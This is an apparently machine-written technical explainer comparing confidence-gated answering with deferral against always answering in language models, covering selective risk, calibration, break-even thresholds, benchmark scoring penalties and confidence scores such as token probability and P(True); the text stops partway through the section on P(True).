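# Confidence-gated answer selection with deferral in language models, compared with forced commitment

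## The two policies and how they are measured

Under confidence-gated answer selection, a question-answering system gives the user a language model's best answer only if the answer's confidence score is high enough. This score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score is too low, the system defers by passing the question to a person or a stronger model, or by replying "I don't know". Under forced commitment, the system always outputs the model's best answer. This requires no design work, because a language model produces text by predicting what comes next and can continue almost any question with something that looks like an answer.

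The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The model was told to reply with a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A user who asked once would have seen a wrong date with nothing to mark it as a guess.

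A gated system could have treated the disagreement among the three attempts as a sign of low confidence. It would still not have found the right date. At most, it could have given no answer instead of a wrong one, or sent the question to someone able to look it up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations (confident falsehoods) are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But common tests discourage abstaining, because an evaluation that counts only accuracy gives a guessed birthday some chance of a point and "I don't know" none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to that reward for guessing.

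### The policies as functions

Let x be a question and f(x) the top candidate, the single answer that the model ranks first. Forced commitment is then

output(x) = f(x), for every x.

The gated policy needs two more things, a confidence score s and a threshold τ:

output(x) = f(x) if s(x, f(x)) ≥ τ, and otherwise defer.

In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this form for models that caption and classify images. Both policies use the same f, and the gate affects only whether the model returns its top-ranked answer, not which answer ranks first. If τ is below every possible score, the gated policy becomes forced commitment.

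Either the model or the software around it can apply the threshold. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) used the software. The model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, returned its choice among five options, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a flag for whether to abstain. Ortiz logged the flag but did not act on it. The system deferred if the confidence was below the threshold, or if the reply was unreadable or lacked a choice or a confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) contains a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its probability of being correct is greater than a given number, and otherwise to return "IDK". The prompt includes two worked examples, with "Paris" as the answer for the capital of France and "IDK" for the exact integer that an unspecified person privately chose yesterday. With such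 a prompt, no outside code applies the threshold, so experiments are needed to determine whether the model's behaviour follows it.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Chow added a rejection channel to the channels for the possible characters, and the machine rejected a character whenever that channel won the comparison. Chow's 1970 paper gives a simpler form, in which the machine rejects a character when the highest probability among the classes falls below a threshold. Rejected characters were rescanned or inspected manually, and Chow noted that they would include some the machine would have read correctly. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the field the name "selective classification" and a general theory of the trade-off between answering more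 often and making fewer errors, with ordinary classification as the special case in which the model always answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) then applied the method to deep networks that classify photographs. The later move to language models brought a new difficulty. A character reader can give a probability to each entry on a short list, but the number of possible sentences is unlimited, and Sarkar and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities are then often unattainable.

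### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs only. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, let g(x) be 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it defers, let y be the correct answer, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E for the average over all inputs,

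coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage.

Without the division by coverage, a system could lower its risk by answering fewer questions, even if the answers it kept were no better than those it withheld.

In Ortiz's results on 300 questions about short videos, the system got 23.6% of its answers wrong at 98.7% coverage (about 70 of 296) and 9.4% wrong at 63.7% coverage (about 18 of 191). The higher threshold cut the selective risk by more than half. It also withheld 105 more answers, of which 52 were wrong and 53 were right, and withholding correct answers is the loss that Chow had described. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral.

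Selective risk alone is a poor basis for choosing between systems, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and defers on the other 99 has a selective risk of zero. A fair comparison matches coverage, so that both systems answer the same share of inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv made such a comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using one classifier with two confidence scores. The first score was the classifier's largest output. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, measured how much the output varied when the network was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the largest output and more than 20% with dropout. The classifier's top candidates were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from which ones each score accepted.

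The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. A designer can choose a point on it by fixing a target risk and answering as much as possible, or by fixing a target coverage and erring as little as possible. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems.

### Calibration and discrimination

A gate can be no better than its confidence score, which can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly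 chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model that attached 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would be very badly calibrated, since none of its 95% answers would be correct. Its AUROC would still be 1, and a threshold of 97% would release every right answer and no wrong ones. A model that was right on 70% of questions and attached 70% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. No threshold would be useful for this model, because a threshold of 70% or below would release every answer and a higher one would release none.

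An experiment by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), reported in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, produced something close to the second model. They trained models to decide, before attempting a query, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. One version of the small model Qwen3-4B, trained on a stronger model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics queries. It could solve 81.8% of them, counting a query as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. Although the two rates nearly matched, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by never delegating. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, made the right decision on 87.8% of queries.

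For a gate, discrimination usually matters more than calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume only that their score ranks answers, because they choose the threshold afterwards by testing it on examples with known answers. Calibration becomes essential when someone sets the threshold in advance as a probability, as in the "IDK" prompt above.

The ranking also has to hold from one question to the next, so a score that is good enough to choose the top candidate can still be a bad gate. Sarkar and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Its scores worked well for relative judgments, such as which of several labels best suits a picture. But equally good matches got quite different scores depending on the kind of picture, so a single threshold for all pictures performed rather weakly.

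### Deferral, abstention and refusal

When the gate withholds an answer, what the user gets depends on whether there is a recipient, meaning a person, stronger model or further procedure that takes over the case. Deferral is the general term for withholding the top candidate. Abstention is deferral with no recipient, so the user gets only "I don't know". Abstention and deferral to a recipient can have the same coverage and selective risk but differ greatly in value, because the recipient may still get the case right, though this takes the recipient's time. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by giving the decision not to answer its own reward, which represents the usefulness of whatever happens next. The paper calls that decision abstention even when a human expert or a more capable model takes over, as does much of the literature.

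Refusing a harmful request is different from deferring for lack of confidence, although the literature often calls both abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and lists three grounds for it: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* goes beyond what any model could know because the novel does not exist. In the paper's scheme, a model should also refuse a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

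The lock-picking case shows why a confidence threshold is the wrong tool for refusals. A model may be able to write that tutorial well and with high confidence, so no sensible threshold would stop it. Lowering the threshold to get more trivia answered also shouldn't release instructions that the model ought to withhold. Wen and colleagues therefore use separate functions for whether a query is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether the query and response accord with human values. The gated policy applies a threshold only to the confidence function. Ambiguous questions don't fit neatly into these categories, because a model can be very sure of the date of one *Casino Royale* without knowing that the user meant another.

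The three grounds for abstention may be less separate inside a model. For each ground, Itai and colleagues computed the average difference in Qwen3-4B's internal activations between queries that call for abstention and closely matched ones that do not. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model was running. Doing this for one ground also changed how often the model abstained on the other two. The study used a small model and constructed queries, but the result suggests that training a model to say "I don't know" more often could also change how readily it refuses.

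### A worked example

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and someone has sorted them by confidence score into five groups of 20 and checked the top candidate for each question. The figures are invented.

| Confidence group | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| High | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Middle | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Low | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Lowest | 20 | 6 | 30% |
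| All | 100 | 66 | 66% |

Under forced commitment all 100 top candidates go out, and the accuracy is 66%.

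## When deferring is worth more than answering

Whether 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones make a good result depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. In a comparison from Kalai and colleagues, an invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented load limit for a lift could do a lot. Once each outcome has a numerical value, simple algebra gives the rule for when to answer and when to defer.

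### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and a deferral is worth v points. The value v stands for whatever follows the deferral. It is zero if the user gets "I don't know" and is no worse off, positive if a recipient will probably solve the case, and negative if the delay does harm. If the top candidate has probability p of being correct, answering is worth on average

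p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

Deferring is worth v. Answering is worth more when (1 + L)p − L > v, which rearranges to

p > t, where t = (L + v)/(1 + L).

Answering and deferring are worth the same when p, the probability that the answer is correct, equals the break-even probability t. The designer sets a separate cutoff, τ, on the confidence score. If the score is calibrated, the right τ equals t. Otherwise, the right τ is the score at which accuracy drops to t.

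A larger penalty for wrong answers raises t, and so does a larger reward for deferring. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of incentives for abstaining, tells the model in one prompt that it will score 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The formula gives t = (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. If "I don't know" scored 0, t would be 0.5.

Confidence should affect the choice between answering and deferring only if the value of a deferral, v, lies between −L and 1. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) imposes the same condition on costs, requiring a rejection to cost more than a correct classification and less than an error. If a deferral were worse than an error, the system should answer everything, and if it were better than a correct answer, the system should answer nothing.

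Chow's rule is the same rule with the outcomes scored differently. Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should answer when p > 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. It points out that once p is known to be above 0.8, its exact value doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

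Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that the error rate follows directly from the rejection rate. When the threshold rises slightly above t, the newly rejected cases have an error probability of about 1 − t. A designer with exact probabilities could therefore calculate the error rate by counting rejections at each threshold, without knowing any correct answers, but language models seldom provide probabilities that exact.

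### Penalties and equivalent scoring schemes

If a deferral is worth nothing, the formula simplifies to t = L/(1 + L), so the penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. At a penalty of 3, an answer that is 75% likely to be right is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as deferring. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which would make answering break even at two thirds. The version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 has the correct figure.

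If C, W and D are the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a deferral, answering is better than deferring when the probability of being correct is above (D − W)/(C − W). Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change this threshold, so many scoring schemes that look different amount to the same rule.

Kalai and colleagues reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. A wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, which they find easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to guess only when more than 75% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before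 they answer, deducts 4 points for an error. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 deducts 1.

| Scoring scheme | Correct | Wrong | Deferral | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net score | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chow's costs with c = 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, at t = 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

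All of these schemes value a deferral the same whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. The two values may differ if, say, the questions that the model gets right are also the ones that the recipient finds easy. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with four payoffs that allows for this. It uses two differences: the gain from releasing a right answer over withholding it, and the gain from withholding a wrong answer over releasing it. The threshold is the second gain divided by the sum of the two. If both kinds of deferral are worth v, this reduces to (L + v)/(1 + L).

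### How much a gate gains

For one deferred case, the gain over answering is v − [(1 + L)p − L], which equals (1 + L)(t − p). Averaged over all inputs, the gain of the gated policy over forced commitment is

gain = (1 + L) × (deferral rate) × (t − accuracy among the deferred cases).

Deferring is therefore worth more than answering exactly when the answers the gate withholds would have been right less often than t. This condition does not require calibration, and an operator can check it by grading a sample of the withheld answers.

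*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a matching result for a system that always defers. The gain over always abstaining is coverage times (accuracy among the answered cases − t), on the scale where an error scores 0 and an abstention scores t. On the present scale, this gain is multiplied by 1 + L. Together, the two results show that a gate beats both answering everything and answering nothing when accuracy is above t among the answers it releases and below t among those it withholds.

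The table below applies this to the 100 questions of the worked example, with v = 0. Each row releases one more confidence group than the row above it.

| Groups answered | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Top two | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Top three | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Top four | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
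| All (forced commitment) | 66 | 34 | 66 | 32 | −36 |

With no penalty, t is 0 and every answer with any chance of being right is worth giving. Forced commitment scores 66, and deferring can only lower that score.

With a penalty of 1, t is 0.5. Forced commitment scores 66 − 34 = 32. Deferring the lowest group, which is right only 30% of the time, raises the score to 40. This matches the gain given by the formula, 2 × 20 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 8. Deferring the next group up doesn't change the score, because that group is right exactly half the time. Deferring too much can erase the gain. If the system defers all three of the lower groups, the score falls back to 32, because those 60 cases are together right 50% of the time.

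With a penalty of 3, t is 0.75, forced commitment scores 66 − 3 × 34 = −36, and the best policy answers only the top two groups and scores 24. The gain of 60 points is 4 × 60 × (0.75 − 0.5), and it requires no improvement in the model's ability to answer. A system that returned "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which also beats forced commitment here.

### Which answer to release

The derivation compared deferring only with releasing the top candidate, which is safe when all errors carry the same penalty L. Releasing a candidate that has probability q of being correct has expected value (1 + L)q − L. This value rises with q, so the most probable candidate is the most valuable one to release. If its probability is below t, every other candidate's probability is too.

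This argument fails when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a lift's limit being ten people and 40% to it being eight. A correct answer is worth 1, understating the limit is worth 0, and overstating it is worth −9. Answering "ten" then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, answering "eight" has an expected value of 0.4, and deferring is worth 0. Forced commitment would output "ten", the worst of the three choices. A gate on the top candidate would defer, which is safer than answering "ten" but worth less than answering "eight", the second-ranked candidate.

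The remedy is to pick the candidate with the highest expected payoff and then compare that payoff with v. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* extends Chow's rule to unequal costs in this way, by minimising total expected cost. This method requires more from the model, which must supply a probability for every serious candidate.

If the penalty depends only on which answer the system releases, a simpler version gives each answer its own threshold. For example, a system that sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "can wait" might lose 19 points for a wrong "can wait" and 1 point for a wrong "urgent". With v = 0, it should release "can wait" only above 95% confidence and "urgent" only above 50%, and pass everything else to a nurse.

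### Grading and confidence targets

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the first column of the table above, which has no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. As in the birthday example, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", and at least one answer has some chance of being right. The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, and the result's importance depends on how many tests use this grading.

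"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some invented facts could get 5 or 6.

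Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left most questions unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 points puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, which suggests that o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

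*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if more than t confident, along with the scoring rule: a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams have similarly penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the Mathematical Association of America's competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

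Penalties alone are an old idea, but the preprint argues that announcing them changes how models compare. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does best under a large penalty and a bold one under a small penalty, so no model is best at every setting unless it is always right. Stating the threshold lets one model adjust its caution to each question and do best at every setting. The preprint also recommends adding stated thresholds to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many accuracy tests that reward guessing.

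Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models of late 2025. They added a gate that had the model answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the gate cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the gated version scored better with no penalty (0.73 against 0.71) and with a penalty of 1 (0.55 against 0.46). The other three models showed the same pattern.

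Part of that result comes from the design, because at a penalty of zero the researchers changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gate was also ahead, by 0.52 to 0.43, under an unstated penalty of 1. Stating the rule lets the developer reduce errors without giving up accuracy. However, a model may not follow the rule, and Moon found that small open models barely responded to the threshold they were given.

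### Objections to setting a penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a benchmark does not need the true value of L. Nobody knows that value, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the question, the application and the user, and the paper calls penalties based on real harms impractical for this reason. If every question comes with a stated threshold, the grading is objective even when the thresholds are arbitrary or random, and a model that does well at many thresholds can probably adapt to whichever one a user needs.

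Subramani and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by scoring a confidence measure at every threshold from 0 to 1. At each threshold, they compare the value of the measure's decisions with that of a perfect judge of correctness, then take the average. On a task with 50% accuracy, a measure that assigns 50% confidence to every answer leads a system to answer everything when the threshold is below 0.5 and nothing when it is above. This scores 0.75, compared with 1 for the perfect judge. The method is a good way to compare confidence measures, but an operator deploying one must still choose a threshold.

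A rough guess at the penalty is often good enough for that operator. Suppose the true penalty in the worked example is 3. An operator who thought it was 1.5 would set t at 0.6, answer the top three groups and score 20. One who thought it was 9 would set t at 0.9, answer only the highest group and score 16. Both scores are much closer to the best possible 24 than to the −36 of forced commitment. A slightly wrong threshold changes only the decisions on cases near the break-even point, where answering and deferring are worth almost the same. Forced commitment also depends on a guess about the penalty, because if a deferral is worth 0, answering everything is the right policy only when errors carry no penalty or the model's confidence is always above the threshold.

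Differences between users are harder to deal with. A threshold that earns 24 points for a user with a penalty of 3 withholds 30 correct answers from a user who doesn't mind errors. The threshold can vary by user without changing the model or the score. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of a rejection as c(x), a function of the input, and a similar function could cover users, but someone would have to supply it. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test with a stated rule doesn't measure how well a model judges from the request alone how bad a mistake would be. The scheme also gives every wrong answer the same penalty, whether a date is off by a day or a century.

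The other objection is that developers may not adopt the remedy. Kalai and colleagues see adoption as the hard part because the managers of influential leaderboards would have to change how they score. Specialized hallucination tests have not been widely adopted, according to the 2025 AI Index, an annual Stanford report that the preprint quotes. Since then, Anthropic's net score has subtracted one point for each error, and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* has subtracted four. But *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does not give the products it tests its scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues say testers could add a prompt that states the net score's rule. Both evaluations have therefore adopted the penalty, the older half of the proposal, but not the stated target.

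Operators can apply the threshold in software outside the model, without waiting for leaderboards to change. Developers still affect the quality of the confidence score, and a model selected for confident guessing may produce poor scores.

### When forced commitment is the better policy

By the same formula, the gate is a mistake when errors do little harm and deferring has no value of its own, because L and t are then both close to 0. Someone who wants ten possible names for a cat loses almost nothing from a bad one, so a model that withheld its doubtful suggestions would only be less useful.

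Delay can also make v negative. A driver who is 200 metres from a junction and asks which exit to take can't use a reply that comes after the junction. With L = 1 and v = −0.5, the threshold drops to 0.25, so the system should sometimes give an answer that is probably wrong. If v falls to −L, the system should always answer.

Deferral also loses its value when there is no capable recipient. If the recipient answers every deferred case, is right with probability r and can be consulted without penalty, then v = (1 + L)r − L, and t equals r. Deferring is then better than answering only if the recipient is more likely to be right than the model, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap model that passes its low-confidence questions to an expensive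 one. If the expensive model is always right, raising the cutoff never adds errors, and the best cutoff is the lowest that keeps errors within the allowed limit. If the expensive model also makes mistakes, raising the cutoff increases total errors wherever the cheap model was more accurate.

A gate is also pointless if its score is unrelated to correctness. The deferred cases are then a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them is the same as its overall accuracy, which is 66% in the worked example. With a penalty of 1, random deferral loses points because 66% is above the 50% threshold. With a penalty of 3, it gains points because 66% is below the 75% threshold, but deferring every case gains more. So either always answering or always deferring is at least as good as any gate that uses such a score, and always answering (forced commitment) is the better choice if overall accuracy is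 above the threshold t.

Finally, on a multiple-choice question the threshold may be too low to cause any deferrals. If exactly one of K options is correct, their probabilities add up to 1, so the most probable option has a probability of at least 1/K. The model therefore never defers if the threshold is below 1/K. With v = 0, this happens whenever the penalty is below 1/(K − 1), which is one third of a point for four options. At exactly that penalty, a blind guess is worth 0 on average, and someone who can rule out even one option should answer. The 1/K minimum holds for the correct probabilities, but a model that falls for trick questions can be right less often than chance. For such questions, even a very low threshold is useful if the score can identify them.

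## How the top candidate is chosen and its confidence scored

The calculations so far took the top candidate and its score as given. To produce them, a system first ranks the possible answers to a question and picks the top one. It then gives that answer a score that it can compare with the scores of answers to other questions. The system can use the same quantity for both steps, or it can pick an answer by majority vote and score it with a separate check.

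### Picking the answer

On a multiple-choice question, the system can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and choose the most probable one. Free text has no fixed list of options, so systems only approximate the most probable text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at every step.

The most probable text may not express the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives 30% probability to one wording of a wrong answer and 20% to each of three wordings of the right one. The most probable text is wrong, although the right answer has 60% in total. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that agree and choosing the largest group. Alternatively, a verifier, which is a model trained to judge answers, can score every candidate, and the system chooses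 the one with the highest score. This method can select a right answer that appeared in only one sample, but it can also select a persuasive wrong one.

Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 among three answers. The top candidate is the answer with seven votes. Its agreement is 7/10 = 0.7, and its margin over the runner-up is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Either number could serve as the confidence score, but they can rank questions differently. A 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split have the same agreement but margins of 0.4 and 0.6. Both scores are also rough estimates. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer gets six, seven or eight votes in only about 70% of ten-sample sets.

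Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven methods that weight each vote by the confidence of the sample behind it, using eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Some of the same scores were good at separating right answers from wrong ones across questions, so a score that barely helps choose among candidate answers can still be useful for deciding whether to answer or defer.

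### Long lists of candidates

Models find it harder to pick the right answer as the list of options grows. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists with exactly one right answer. On a medical diagnosis task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The smaller open models did worse, and one fell to about 0% with 640 options.

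The length of the prompt explains only part of this. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text reduced the open models' performance by at most 8.5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also found that the score of the right answer fell sharply as they added options, while the scores of the wrong ones stayed fairly stable. The models also favoured options near the top of the list, even when the researchers reversed the numbering.

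Accuracy improved when the model picked a winner from each of several small groups of options, then chose among the winners in further rounds. It also improved when the model saw the options in several shuffled orders and the system combined its choices. With 160 options, each method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points on two tasks.

A gate threshold chosen on five-option questions will probably be wrong for questions with 160 options, because the right answer scores lower among that many. With knockout rounds, the final round's score is also incomplete, because a model may score one finalist far above the other when the right answer was eliminated in the first round.

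### What each score needs

| Score | What goes in | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities for the tokens of its answer | None |
| P(True) | The probabilities of "True" and "False" in reply to a follow-up question | One short pass |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating, as text | A few tokens or one more call |
| Agreement | Several sampled answers | One full answer per extra sample |
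| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a test of whether two mean the same | As for agreement, plus the comparisons |
| Probe | Internal activations and, for training, questions with known answers | Almost none once trained |

Companies that offer a model only through an interface often hide its token probabilities and nearly always hide its activations. When both are hidden, users can still score confidence with stated confidence, agreement or semantic entropy.

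### Token probability and length

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For an answer with n tokens, the log-probability of the whole text is the sum

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have a lower sum. Five tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, and twenty such tokens have 0.12. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, n, gives the average log-probability, which is the same for both answers.

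In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) studied both versions as rules for passing questions from a small model to a larger one. The sum tended to defer long outputs regardless of quality, and the average over-corrected and deferred short ones. Both versions can also miss one uncertain token among many confident ones. In "The lift can carry eight people", a model might be sure of every word except "eight", which a score based on the least probable token would catch. Gupta and colleagues tried that score and other quantiles (cut-off points in the sorted list of token probabilities) on Google's FLAN-T5 models. No single quantile worked best on every task, and a small rule trained on several of them was the most consistent.

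Length sometimes helps predict whether an answer is correct, because harder problems tend to get longer answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that averaging log-probabilities instead of summing them lowered the AUROC, and that length alone was a competitive score. In Althoubi's tests, length alone had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Its performance also dropped more than that of the other scores when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to other kinds of benchmarks. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, but this fell to 0.47 when Althoubi removed the effect of length.

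A new confidence score should have to outperform one based on answer length, under grading that favours neither. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that length-based scores did well when the grader counted overlapping words but came last when a language model did the grading. Word-overlap grading favoured short answers, so it inflated the results of any score that also favoured them.

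Token probabilities can also be more informative for some kinds of output than for others. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* studied a small model that either filled in a product attribute or abstained. The average log-probability was more informative about filled-in values than about abstentions, so using a single threshold for both worked poorly.

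### What token probability measures

These problems concern how to turn many token probabilities into one number. Questions with only two possible answers allow a cleaner test. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) took the gap between the two answers' logits (a model's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities) and asked whether it behaves like a measure of evidence or merely correlates with accuracy.

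In one task, the model judged which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers varied the difference in contrast and generated many images at each level with different irrelevant details. If the gap reflects noisy evidence, it should grow with the contrast difference when the model is right and shrink when the model is wrong, because strong evidence produces an error only when noise pushes the decision just past the boundary, which leaves a small gap. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed this pattern in all three visual tasks. On the contrast task, the gap predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the image's actual difficulty.

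A gate needs this pattern because it gives errors on easy questions low scores. The pattern also appeared in 50,000 comparisons of city populations, where the model was right only 61.8% of the time. It appeared only partly when models had to count or find objects in blurred scenes. The gap still helped predict whether answers were correct, but for wrong answers it did not shrink as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the score had failed or their theory did not fit the task.

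Qwen was also allowed to withdraw its contrast judgments, with an instruction to keep an answer only if it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 99.95%, so the model ranked its answers very well, but it kept only 12.3% of them. The withdrawn answers had been right 91.2% of the time, so its cutoff was much too strict for the 60% instruction.

Token probability is also a weaker measure of confidence in reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. By the time such a model reaches the answer token, its earlier text may have already determined the answer, so the token's probability mostly reflects what the chain concluded. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off and fitted a linear rule that combined six scores. The weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a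 higher probability lowered the combined score. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes. These weights depend on the other five scores in the rule, so they are weaker evidence than a reversal in log-probability's own AUROC would be.

### Asking the model whether it is right

P(True) comes from a second question. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the logits for "True" and "False" as the next token:

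P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "True" − logit of "False"))).

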